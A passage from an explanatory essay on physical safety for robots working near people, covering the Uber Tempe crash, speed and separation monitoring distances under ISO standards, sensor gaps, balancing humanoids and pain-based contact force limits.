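The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The software predicted where an object would go from its label and its past positions. For example, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a lane would continue along that lane. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its past positions. It gave objects labelled "other" no direction of travel, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. The woman was walking steadily across the road, but her label kept changing, so the software kept discarding the positions that showed this. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

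Braking was also late because the software was designed to wait. When it detected an emergency, it held off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when avoiding her would already have taken harder braking than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared. After the delay, the collision was still unavoidable within that limit. In that situation, the software was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

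A rough calculation from the NTSB's figures shows that a correct prediction 2.6 seconds before impact, which the changing labels prevented, could still have saved her without an emergency manoeuvre. The car was then about 48 metres from her. Braking within Uber's own limits, including the limit on how quickly braking could build up, would have stopped it in about 42 metres, ignoring computing delays.

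The NTSB named the human operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had looked down towards where her phone was in the console 23 times in about the last three minutes. The NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement with the factory braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 miles per hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

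After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it keeps an object's past positions when its label changes, allows for people crossing anywhere, and brakes without the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. In *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, on the System Safety mailing list, an engineer argued that an ordinary hazard analysis should have exposed the poor choice of categories before anyone drove the car.

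Much of this applies to robots. A warehouse robot that tracks objects should keep an object's path even when its label switches between "box" and "person", and should treat an unknown object as something that may move. It should also have a separate protective system that doesn't depend on the main software's labels, since a bored supervisor can't be relied on to do the same job. An end-to-end VLA, however, may have no label or track, so investigators of a similar failure could have no log of either.

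Other parts don't carry over to robots. A car at 20 metres per second carries 400 times as much energy per kilogram as a robot moving at one metre per second, and the robot can stop in a far shorter distance. But a robot may not get 5.6 seconds of warning, because people are often already within its reach when they do something unexpected. A robot arm also touches things all day as part of its job, which a car never needs to do.

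### Needless stops

The most practical objection to a cautious default is that the robot would hardly ever move. In *Integrating Occlusion Monitoring into Human Tracking* (2012), Shackleford, Szabo and colleagues at the US standards institute NIST note that a strict version, in which the robot shuts down whenever something partly blocks even one sensor, would "greatly diminish" how much it could work with people. *Methods for Collision-Free Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots in Unknown Cluttered Environments* (2014) also points out that treating every hidden area as a possible moving obstacle makes a robot more conservative.

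How much this matters depends on how often the robot stops needlessly. In the example from Rachman and colleagues, the robot makes 10,000 movements a day. If a needless stop takes ten seconds and 1% of movements trigger one, the robot loses about 17 minutes a day. If 20% do, it loses more than five and a half hours, and a shift manager will look for a way to turn the protection off. Uber's engineers gave way to much the same pressure themselves, weakening the car's braking with a one-second delay because they feared false alarms.

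When the evidence that something is a person is weaker, it makes sense for a robot to respond in a less disruptive way than a full stop. It can slow down for an unidentified heap and stop only if the heap moves or the gap becomes small. The University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation* describes a research system that slows the robot or warns its operator, depending on the hazard a neural network detects in the camera images.

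Some evidence suggests that a robot can be cautious and still get its work done. Uber reported no rise in false alarms after removing its one-second delay, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) tested a planner that assumed hidden road users at three simulated intersections. The planner avoided every collision and still got through traffic fast enough. Three road scenes are a small test, and a cluttered bedroom has many more blind spots than an intersection. The same paper suggests reducing blind spots by having the robot remember what it has already seen. If the space behind a sofa was empty one second ago, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second can have got at most 1.5 metres into it.

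Better sensor coverage also reduces needless stops, because it lets the robot confirm that more of the space around it is empty. Some designs relax a robot's onboard protection while fixed cameras show an empty area, so safety then depends heavily on the cameras' reliability. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) points out that stopping before every possible collision can be impossible when sensors don't cover all directions. It defines a weaker guarantee, under which the robot is responsible for avoiding obstacles within its view, and everyone else is responsible for not running into it from outside its view. That division is reasonable between two robots, but a toddler behind a kitchen robot can't be expected to follow it.

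### When stopping does harm

Vu's account of FreeMove relies on the principle, common in this field, that "a stationary robot is assumed to be safe". In motion planning, passive safety means that the robot is at rest whenever a collision could occur. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) calls this a weak guarantee for cars, because other traffic may still hit a stopped car. Some robots are dangerous at rest even if nothing hits them.

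A balancing robot falls over if it loses power. Agility put the safety controller for an early Digit outside the robot, and a break in communication made the robot fall, which the company admits created new risks. Agility then moved the controller on board and added a category 1 stop. This keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down, then cuts the power, as Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains. Heise's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* reports that the power stays on until the robot can stop without falling. Digit 5 goes a step further by sitting down, which leaves it less far to fall.

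A controlled stop takes time, however, and requires working balance software. If that software has failed, the robot may fall anyway. This is one reason to keep people further from a walking robot than from a wheeled one. Claims Journal describes legged humanoids as less predictable and riskier near people than wheeled robots.

An arm that freezes after trapping someone's hand against a table keeps pressing on it. The usual response is to back the arm up a few centimetres along the path it just took, or to let its joints go slack so the person can push it away. Either can be the wrong choice, because backing up could trap someone on the other side and a slack arm drops whatever it is carrying.

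A robot that freezes with a pan of hot oil over a child has also chosen a bad place to stop. The earlier calculation leaves this out, because it counts no harm from stopping when a person really is there. If K is that harm, the robot should stop when

p(H − K) > (1 − p)S

When K is larger than H, stopping is the worse choice no matter how certain the robot is that it has found a person. Builders then need to compare more than two actions. With the pan, the best action is probably to keep it level and move it slowly back over the counter it came from, where the cameras have just shown empty space.

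Kim and colleagues generalise this idea with a backup manoeuvre. Before each movement, the robot checks that it could still carry out a chosen safe response, such as braking, retreating or sitting down. The builder has to choose that response for the robot and the task, and a poor choice leaves the robot with few movements it can make. Their proof covers collisions with moving obstacles, but not hazards such as spilled oil or a trapped hand.

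### Tasks that require contact

Some of the most valuable work robots could do is within arm's reach of people. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids hand cups of coffee to frail residents. A robot that stopped whenever someone came close could never hand over a cup, and one that helped a resident out of a chair would have to push and pull on them. Researchers have begun to test how well safeguards work in tasks that need forceful contact.

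In a handover, the robot is sure that a person is there, so p is close to 1 and the stop threshold doesn't help. Safety then depends on lowering H, mainly by limiting speed and force. If the robot is handing over hot coffee, filling the cup less or fitting a lid also lowers H. Permission to make contact can also be limited to one part of the robot, so that its hand may slowly approach the resident's hand while its elbow and other arm keep clear of everyone, including the resident. If a visiting child reaches for the cup, the robot should draw it back. This requires telling the child's hand from the resident's, so even a light, slow and soft robot needs some recognition for this task.

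## How far away must a robot stay?

When a task doesn't call for contact, a robot can protect people by keeping its distance. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) calculates that distance, allowing for a person who keeps walking towards the robot while it stops. Even with SSM, someone can still walk into a robot that has stopped.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the calculation in 2016 in ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people. ISO (2025) moved most of the specification's requirements into ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot installations. That standard has a mandatory annex on the separation distance.

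### Calculating the distance

A robot under SSM repeats the same cycle many times a second:

1. Sensors measure the gap between the nearest person and the nearest moving part of the robot.
2. The controller looks up or calculates the protective separation distance, the smallest gap it may allow at that moment.
3. If the gap is comfortably larger, the robot runs at full speed. As the gap shrinks the robot may slow down, and if the gap reaches the limit the robot makes a protective stop.
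4. Once the person has moved away, the robot resumes.

*A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes an early system at NIST that used laser scanners to measure where people were and how fast they moved. The system used the robot's reported position and speed to calculate the safe distance, then sent the robot a command to stop or restart.

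The protective separation distance S_p is a sum of six distances:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Both Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, and Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, give this formula from the ISO specification. Call the robot's reaction time T_r and its stopping time T_s. The person's share, S_h, is their speed v_h added up over both periods:

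S_h = ∫ v_h(t) dt, from t₀ to t₀ + T_r + T_s

If the person walks at a constant speed v_h, this distance is v_h(T_r + T_s). The robot, moving at speed v_r, travels S_r = v_r·T_r before it begins braking. If it then brakes steadily, its average speed while braking is half of v_r, so S_s = v_r·T_s / 2.

In one example, a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm moving at 1.0 metre per second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

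| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | Distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m |
| S_r | Distance the robot covers before it starts braking | 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.10 m |
| S_s | Distance the robot covers while braking | 1.0 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.15 m |
| C | Intrusion allowance: how far a body part can enter the sensor's field before the sensor registers it | 0.20 m |
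| Z_d + Z_r | Uncertainty in the person's position and in the robot's | 0.10 m |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | 1.19 m |

The person covers more than half of the 1.19 metres. The walking speed of 1.6 metres per second comes from ISO 13855, a standard on how far to place safeguards from a machine. A system that doesn't measure people's speed has to assume this value, but people can move faster. For a fast arm, Himmelsbach and colleagues calculated a distance of 2.92 metres if the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and 3.82 metres if the person approaches at 2.5. In the example above, the same change raises the distance from 1.19 to 1.55 metres.

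Distances for real robots vary widely, partly because researchers calculate the terms differently. Svarny and colleagues calculated 1.17 metres for a KUKA arm moving at 1.0 metre per second, with a measured stopping time of 0.43 seconds. They set the intrusion allowance to zero because nobody could enter their test area undetected, and they assumed steady braking. ISO's most cautious version, which assumes that the arm keeps its full speed until the moment it stops, would have given 1.38 metres. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) gives about 0.8 metres for a small UR3 arm moving at 0.5 metres per second.

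The smallest figure, 0.236 metres for a UR10e arm, comes from *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) and would put people much too close to the robot. It leaves out the intrusion allowance and the uncertainty in the person's position, and its reaction time of 4 milliseconds covers two cycles of the robot's control loop but no sensor delay. It also combines a top speed of 5 metres per second with a stopping distance of 5 centimetres, but an arm braking steadily from that speed over the stated 0.1 seconds would travel 25 centimetres.

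### The cost of a slow reaction

Suppose only the policy can stop the arm, and it must finish half a second of an action chunk before it uses a new camera image. The person and the robot both keep moving during that time, so the extra delay adds (1.6 + 1.0) × 0.5 = 1.3 metres, and the protective separation distance grows from 1.19 to 2.49 metres.

Slowing the robot down shortens the required distance less than one might expect. In the table, only the robot's speed changes, while braking strength and allowances stay the same.

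| Robot speed | Distance needed | With 0.5 s of extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| Almost zero | 0.46 m | 1.26 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.61 m | 1.54 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.79 m | 1.84 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.19 m | 2.49 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 2.22 m | 4.02 m |

Facing kitchen counters are usually about 1.1 to 1.2 metres apart. With the extra delay, even a robot that barely moves needs 1.26 metres, so it could not work while someone stood at the opposite counter. Without the delay, the arm could move at only about 7 centimetres per second, assuming the robot and the person each take up 35 centimetres of a 1.2-metre gap and leave half a metre between them. A home robot that relied on separation alone would therefore have to stand still for much of dinner preparation.

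A robot has more room in a warehouse than in a home. Aisles range from under two metres wide, for specialised trucks, to about 3.5 metres, where ordinary forklifts have to turn. In a 3.5-metre aisle, a robot 60 centimetres wide on one side would be roughly 2.4 metres from a person on the other. It could pass at 1.0 metre per second if it reacted in 0.1 seconds, but if it took half a second longer to react, it would have to slow down for every person it passed.

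Actual delays can be longer than half a second. π0.7 has a delay of about three quarters of a second, which increases the example distance to 3.1 metres. On the heavier UR5e arms, the delay can reach about 1.5 seconds, which increases the distance to 5.1 metres. Sensors also add delay. The thermal cameras that Himmelsbach and colleagues tested update seven times a second, so an image can be a seventh of a second old before the next one arrives. At the example's speeds, that adds 37 centimetres.

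Builders can avoid most of this by keeping the policy out of the stopping circuit. In an ordinary factory cell, the reaction time consists of the scanner's response, one cycle of the safety controller and the time the brakes take to engage. The same circuit could halt a VLA's arm in the middle of a chunk, however long the network takes to produce its next output, and the distance would go back to 1.19 metres. The policy should then discard the rest of the old chunk before it resumes, because the person may have moved something or may still be standing in the arm's path.

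Measuring the person's position quickly and accurately also shortens the distance a robot must keep. According to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024), some methods let an arm keep working with a person only about 0.2 metres away. These methods calculate every place the robot and the person could reach before the robot stops, and they need a continuous measurement of the person's pose. That is hard to provide on a robot whose view of people is blocked by an open fridge door.

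### Sensors and what they miss

| Sensor | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Safety laser scanner | Distance to objects in one flat plane | Anything above or below the plane, or behind another object |
| Light curtain | Whether something breaks a row of light beams | A person who is already inside |
| 3D camera | Distance to every visible surface | People behind objects; some dark or reflective surfaces |
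| Radar | Distance and movement, even through dust | People who keep very still; hands and other small parts; anything behind metal |
| Pressure mat | Weight on a patch of floor | Someone leaning in from outside, or too light to trigger it |
| Capacitive skin on the arm | Changes in the electric field close to the arm | Anything more than a few centimetres away |

Himmelsbach and colleagues put the range of one commercial capacitive skin, on Bosch's APAS robot, at two to five centimetres. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers five centimetres in about 0.03 seconds, before the arm in the example has begun to brake. Such a skin can soften a collision or detect a slow approach, but it can't provide the separation the formula requires.

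3D cameras cover much more of the body than a scanner does, but they fail in more complicated ways. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) found that their depth camera gave no valid distance at some edges and reflective surfaces, so they filled those gaps with values from neighbouring pixels. Svarny and colleagues used a network that finds points such as the nose and wrists, and they discarded any point with a confidence below 0.6 because many of those were false alarms. They also had to allow for the flesh around each point, which raised the stopping distance between the robot's hand and the person from 1.17 metres to 1.28 for the nose and 1.33 for a wrist.

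Most of the sensors in the table detect objects without identifying them, so they can't misidentify a child as a cushion. Szabo and colleagues write that their scanners track humans "or any moving objects", and the separation formula works equally well for both. The errors of such sensors are gaps in coverage, which an engineer can find by walking round the robot with a test object.

The price is that the robot also stops for things that cannot be hurt. Himmelsbach and colleagues had this complaint about automated carts, which make an arm slow down whenever they drive past. Their remedy adds a factor T to the formula:

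S_p = S_h·T + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

T is 1 for a person and 0 for a machine, so the distance a robot must keep from a machine doesn't include the walking distance. The paper estimates that this cuts the required distance from 3.5 to 1.5 metres for an arm moving at 2.5 metres per second. Based on the paper's own calculation for a person at normal walking speed, the saving should be closer to 1.6 metres than 2, which is still large.

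To set T, they used a thermal camera and treated anything warmer than 24°C as a person. They measured one man, 183 centimetres tall, at distances of up to four metres in a room at about 22°C. With a narrow-view camera, the readings differed clearly from those of the empty room at every distance. With a wide-angle camera, the readings from 2.5 metres onwards looked much like those of the empty room. A person at that range could therefore be classed as a machine until they were about two metres away, already inside the 2.92 metres that the fast arm needs.

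The paper's discussion notes that the opposite error, mistaking a warm cart for a person, only wastes time. Mistaking a person for a cart is the dangerous error, and a long coat or a hot day could make it more likely. The paper also suggests setting T to the probability that an object is human. This would be a mistake, because if T is 0.5 and the object is a person, the robot reserves room for only half the distance she walks. A probability can help decide whether to treat something as a person, but once the robot does so, it has to reserve the whole walking distance.

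Detectors that set the robot's speed raise a similar problem. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a system in which neural networks locate people in the workspace, and the arm speeds up when every body part is far enough away. If the networks miss someone, the arm can speed up while that person is close to it.

Bajrami and colleagues use a learned detector to help size the protective field of a robot's laser scanner. Their camera watches a robot cell for several shifts, and the detector tracks the people in it and distinguishes those working at the robot from passers-by. The system then recommends a field size, which a safety engineer reviews. Only the laser scanner stops the robot. If the detector misses people, the recommended field may waste time, but the scanner still stops the robot for whatever enters the field. The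 companies involved would not have let the team install the camera without this arrangement.

A robot has to approach the pallet it is unloading, so its builders must exempt the pallet from the robot's minimum distance. That exemption may also cover a worker's hand on the far side of the pallet.

### When the robot's base moves

Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) was developed for robot arms bolted to the floor. An engineer could draw a zone on the factory plan, place scanners around it and test every edge. On a mobile robot, the zone moves with the robot, and the scanner is usually mounted on the base.

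The speeds of the base and arm can add up. If the base drives at 1.0 metre per second while the arm swings forward at 1.0 metre per second, the hand approaches a person at 2.0 metres per second. The earlier table then gives a distance of 2.22 metres instead of 1.19, assuming the whole robot can brake as hard as the arm alone. A loaded base on a smooth floor probably can't, and a hard stop may tip it over or throw off its load.

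Walls and shelves also enter the protective field as the robot drives. Builders therefore store several fields for the robot to switch between, for example from a long field in an open aisle to a short one at a shelf. Bajrami and colleagues note that mobile robots with arms commonly switch fields already, and suggest that cameras could help choose the field for each workstation. They add that adapting a field during operation would need safety-rated perception. Choosing the short field in the wrong place would leave a person unprotected even if every sensor worked correctly.

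When a robot arm is mounted on a mobile platform, ISO 10218-2 does not cover the hazards of the platform's movement. The United States has a separate series of standards for industrial mobile robots, and its final part was published in September, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026). ISO is preparing a comparable international standard.

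### When an arm reaches over the scanned plane

A worker standing just outside the detection zone of a shin-height scanner can lean forward and reach most of a metre into the zone undetected. The intrusion allowance C has to cover that reach. If C is 0.85 metres, about the length of an outstretched arm, the example distance rises from 1.19 to 1.84 metres. The scanner may also miss someone who climbs on a shelf or lies on a high bed, because their legs can be above the plane it scans.

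If the sensor measures distance from the robot's base, the builder also has to add the arm's full reach, because the hand could be anywhere within it. For the KUKA arm, which reaches 0.8 metres, this increased the distance Svarny and colleagues needed from 1.17 to 1.97 metres. Measuring from the moving parts avoids the extra distance, but it requires a 3D sensor that can locate people's heads and hands, which a flat scanner cannot do.

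Two-armed mobile robots combine these problems. When such a robot reaches into a high cupboard, its hands are more than a metre above a shin-height plane and may be beside a person's face.

### When the robot has to balance

Cutting the power is the simplest way to stop most arms, because brakes then clamp the joints. Engineers call this a category 0 stop. According to the manufacturer's figure, which Himmelsbach and colleagues used, the KUKA arm rotates about five degrees further when stopped this way from full speed, moving the outstretched hand 7 centimetres.

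A balancing robot would fall, so its stopping time in the separation formula should run until it reaches a posture that holds without power. Suppose a humanoid walking at 1.0 metre per second reacts in 0.1 seconds and needs one second of slowing steps to come to a safe stance. With the same allowances as before, it needs

1.6 × 1.1 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 1.0 × 1.0 / 2 + 0.3 = 2.66 metres

The one second is assumed, because published descriptions of Digit's stop give the sequence but not the stopping distance. A robot that sits down, as Digit 5 can, may need longer, and it also needs clear floor to sit on.

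If the balance controller fails, a stiff robot 1.7 metres tall can hit anything within 1.7 metres, in whichever direction it falls. A fall from near upright takes roughly a second, during which a person walks 1.6 metres towards it. People would therefore have to stay about 3.3 metres away, before any allowance for sensors or the robot's own walking speed. None of the formula's six terms covers falling, although an engineer could count the fall as part of the stopping distance. A real robot may crumple and reach less far, but its builder would have to show this with fall tests.

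SSM lets a person walk up to a stopped robot and touch it, but a humanoid standing still is still balancing. If the person bumps into it, it may have to swing an arm or take a quick step to stay up. That sudden movement would happen while the two are in contact, and a controller that blocked it would cause a fall. People should therefore stay outside a balancing robot's falling distance until it has sat down or taken hold of something, even when it appears to be at rest.

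ISO is drafting a standard for industrial balancing robots, ISO/CD 25785-1. According to ISO's proposal, the existing standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and the one for industrial arms omits the risks of moving around. Novanta, a supplier that takes part in the drafting, writes in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to the middle of 2028. In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expects humanoids to leave their cages slightly earlier, by about April 2028. Agility's product chief at the time told Automation World in 2025 that the standard's timetable did not constrain the company's work on letting Digit operate outside a work zone.

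### What separation costs in working time

A robot loses time at every protective stop because it must brake, restart and get back up to speed. A smaller protective field causes fewer stops, since fewer people stray into it. But a robot with a smaller field must drive more slowly or brake harder, and a robot with a heavy load can't always brake harder without damaging its drive or the load. Neither the largest nor the smallest field is necessarily the most productive.

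Bajrami and colleagues turned this trade-off into a calculation. For each possible field j, they find the highest speed v_j that the separation formula permits. They then replay the recorded movements of people through that field and count how often the robot would have stopped, which gives a stop rate λ_j. The best field is the one with the lowest value of

c_s·λ_j + c_p·(1 − v_j / v_nom)

where c_s is the time lost per stop, c_p the cost of running slowly and v_nom the robot's normal speed. Because every field faces the same recorded traffic, a quiet shift cannot make one look better than another.

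The method was tested in two working factory cells, each with a horizontal laser scanner. The scanner also monitored a warning field outside the protective field. When a person entered the warning field, the robot slowed in proportion to how far in they had come, so it ran at half speed when they were halfway between the two boundaries. People mostly stood in one small area in front of the workpiece and rarely entered the rest of the zone. In one cell, the method reduced the protective distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres while still meeting the separation requirement. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells.

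This evidence is useful because it comes from real production, but it covers only two cells, and confidentiality agreements kept the underlying data private. Despite the gain, the team could not find more test customers, partly because companies were unwilling to change a safety design that had already passed its acceptance tests.

Savings have been larger in laboratory trials. Bajrami and colleagues cite Scalera and colleagues, whose controller continually resizes the zone around the arm according to its speed and braking ability. It cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed zone, and by up to 26.5% compared with another method that adjusts the zone as the robot moves. Those trials assumed that the system could perceive the person almost perfectly. In an earlier sorting trial described by Himmelsbach and colleagues, resizing the zones saved 10%. Builders can probably expect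 savings closer to the factory result until safety-rated sensors can locate people as well as laboratory systems do.

Svarny and colleagues compared several ways of applying speed and separation monitoring to one task. A KUKA arm picked up and placed objects while a person periodically reached in to replace one, and the arm ran the task 20 times under each rule. The simplest rule stopped the arm whenever a person came within a fixed distance of its base. Other rules measured the distance between individual body parts and the moving arm, which let the person come much closer. Two-stage rules based on those measurements were the fastest of the rules for sharing the space. Under one, the arm slowed from 1.0 to 0.42 metres per second when any tracked body part came within 1.33 metres, and stopped at 0.60 metres. The measured times were shorter still under another, in which the arm stopped only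 for the person's head and otherwise carried on at the lower speed.

None of these robots ran a VLA, and all of them were fixed arms with known tasks. A VLA that changes its route between runs would make the stop rate harder to predict from recorded traffic. The fastest rule in the KUKA trial also gave up strict separation by letting the arm keep moving within reach of the person's hands. It relied on 0.42 metres per second being slow enough to keep a blow to the chest within ISO's contact limits.

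## How hard may a robot touch a person?

The contact limits that the KUKA arm relied on are part of power and force limiting (PFL), which protects people even when no sensor has detected them. The limits come from ISO/TS 15066, and ISO carried them over unchanged into ISO 10218-2, according to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a review of how they work.

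### Bumps and clamps

A transient contact is a brief impact in which the struck body part can move away. In a quasi-static contact, the robot clamps or presses a body part that can't move away, such as a hand caught between a gripper and a table. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reproduces the specification's limits for clamping. ISO/TS 15066 doubles these limits for impacts shorter than half a second, except on the head.

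| Body part | Clamped or pressed | Brief impact |
|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Chest | 140 N | 280 N |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | 130 N |
| Face | 65 N | 65 N |

A force of 140 newtons (N) is about the weight of 14 kilograms.

Some contacts are hard to classify as impact or clamping. *ISO/TS 15066* (2022), a paper on how people interpret the specification, finds two definitions of these categories in it. One depends only on whether the body part can move away, while the other also depends on how long the force lasts. Measuring devices compare the first peak with the impact limit and the force after it with the clamping limit, whether or not the body part was trapped. A 250 N blow to a hand resting on a table could therefore pass the device's test but exceed the clamping limit, which applies under the first definition.

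### The pain studies

ISO set the limits at the onset of pain because pain normally comes before injury and there is little data on mild injuries. The University of Mainz measured pain thresholds in 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, including 57 men and 40 metalworkers. A machine pressed a probe against 29 places on the body with steadily increasing force until the person felt pain. DGUV, the German accident insurer that funded the work, reports in its summary, *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, that the median threshold was 15 N on the chewing muscle and 58 N on the pad of the index finger. The 12,047 measurements caused 16 small bruises.

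These forces are far below the limits of 65 and 140 N, partly because the probe was small. The specification therefore limits pressure as well as force, and a robot has to satisfy both limits. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019) shows that, under both limits, the permitted force rises in proportion to the contact area until it reaches the force limit, then stays there.

The force limits have a weaker basis than the pressure limits. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) report in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* that the force limits came from a literature survey and that nobody had verified them on people. Between 2015 and 2019, the Fraunhofer institute in Magdeburg ran the missing tests on 112 healthy adults of working age. For the impact tests, a pendulum weighing about 6 or 16 kilograms struck each person slightly faster each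 time, up to 1.25 metres per second, until the person said "stop". Participants wore sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't tense up before the blow.

The impact limits proposed from these tests are close to ISO's for the back of the hand (250 N), the forehead (150 N) and the chewing muscle (70 N), but the proposed chest limit is 110 N, well under half of ISO's 280 N. The proposed limits are set at the 75th percentile of the measured thresholds, so three in four people would feel slight pain at or below them. Nobody was injured in the tests, so a 280 N blow to a healthy adult's chest would probably hurt without doing serious damage.

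### From a force limit to a speed limit

A robot's controller can't directly set the force of a collision that hasn't happened, but it can limit the speed. The specification models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. One mass is the robot, the other is the struck body part, and the spring is the person's soft tissue, with stiffness k. When the spring is most compressed, both masses are moving at the same speed. By conservation of momentum, the spring has then stored an energy of ½μv², where v is the speed of the approach and

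1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot

A spring pressed with force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest speed that keeps the force within F:

v = F / √(μk)

The specification defines m_robot as half the mass of the robot's moving parts plus the full mass of its load. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi list the specification's mass and stiffness values for the person: 0.6 kg and 75 newtons per millimetre (N/mm) for a hand, and 40 kg and 25 N/mm for a chest. If a robot with an effective mass of 10 kg hits a hand, μ is 0.57 kg and the robot can move at up to 1.4 metres per second without exceeding the 280 N limit.

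The table compares that robot with a walking humanoid whose whole 60 kg is moving. The last column treats the trapped body part as immovable, as Zanella and colleagues recommend, and uses the clamping limits.

| Body part struck | Effective mass of robot | Highest speed if the part can move away | Highest speed if it is trapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 10 kg | 1.4 m/s | 0.16 m/s |
| Hand | 60 kg | 1.3 m/s | 0.07 m/s |
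| Chest | 10 kg | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Chest | 60 kg | 0.36 m/s | 0.11 m/s |
| Face | 10 kg | 0.14 m/s | 0.08 m/s |
| Face | 60 kg | 0.12 m/s | 0.03 m/s |

The robot's mass matters a great deal when it hits a chest but hardly at all when it hits a free hand, which is so light that either robot knocks it aside. Under the Fraunhofer proposal of 110 N, the 10 kg robot could approach a chest at no more than 0.25 metres per second.

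Trapping the hand cuts the permitted speed by a factor of more than eight. The specification halves the force limit for clamping but leaves the hand's mass at 0.6 kg, as if the hand could still move away. Under that method, the robot could move at 0.68 metres per second, about four times the table's figure for a trapped hand. Zanella and colleagues conclude that the specification's method may underestimate the danger, especially for hands, arms and necks. Even their calculation counts only the energy of the moving robot and leaves out the force added by a motor that keeps pushing.

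Others consider the specification too strict. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (2023) calls the specification's speed limit "severely conservative" for two main reasons. The first is that the specification assumes a collision with no rebound. This objection is weak because the force peaks before any rebound starts, as the derivation by Zanella and colleagues shows. The second, better reason is that the rule for estimating the robot's mass usually gives too high a figure. In some arm positions, however, it gives too low a figure, which makes the resulting speed limit unsafe.

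Recognising people still allows a robot under PFL to move faster. Zanella and colleagues calculated speed limits for a Franka arm, a light research robot, with an empty gripper. The average limit is about 1.5 metres per second if the controller detects that only a chest is within reach and can't be clamped, and calculates the arm's mass for each position. If it can't identify which body part the arm might hit, it has to use the limit for a face and the standard mass estimate, which gives 0.15 metres per second, or 0.10 if clamping is possible. At 0.15 metres per second, moving a cup one metre takes nearly seven seconds.

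### Keeping the force down

Many robots designed to work near people measure the torque in their joints, or estimate it from the motor current, and stop when they feel unexpected resistance. This comes too late for the first blow. In the spring model, the force peaks after

t = (π/2)·√(μ/k)

which is about 4 milliseconds for the hand and 28 for the chest with the 10 kg robot. An arm that takes 0.3 seconds to stop has barely begun to brake. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* likewise reports that stopping on contact does little to reduce the initial peak and mainly helps in the clamping phase. The speed therefore has to be low enough before contact.

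Builders can also make the arm lighter or put springs in its joints, so that less of its mass contributes to the start of an impact. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi try to get a similar effect in software, with a controller that makes the arm respond to a push as if it were lighter. They use the lower mass in the formula to justify a higher speed. This justification is more plausible for a chest than for a hand, where the force may peak before the controller has completed more than a few cycles. Their evidence comes from simulations of two arms.

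Padding works immediately and needs no sensor. Covering the arm with foam that has a stiffness of 25 N/mm reduces the combined stiffness of the foam and a hand from the hand's 75 N/mm to about 19 N/mm, which doubles the permitted speed. The foam has to be more than 11 millimetres thick, because 280 N compresses it by that much and it stops helping once it is fully compressed.

Engineers then check the result with a spring-mounted force gauge. *Conversion Table for Biomechanical Limit Values* (2022), a guide from DGUV's research institute, IFA, gives the example of a robot that could hit someone's hand or arm. The force must stay below 250 N on a stiff gauge that represents the back of the hand, and below 150 N on a softer one that represents the arm. If it doesn't, the installer lowers the robot's speed and measures again. IFA warns that many applications exceed the limits unnecessarily because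 of incorrect safety parameters.

This procedure relies on knowing where the robot might hit someone. An arm that repeats one program has a few obvious places to test, such as where the gripper comes down on the table. A VLA can take a different route on each run, so its builder has to test the worst combinations of posture, speed and load, or set one speed cap low enough for all of them.

### Knives, pans and crates

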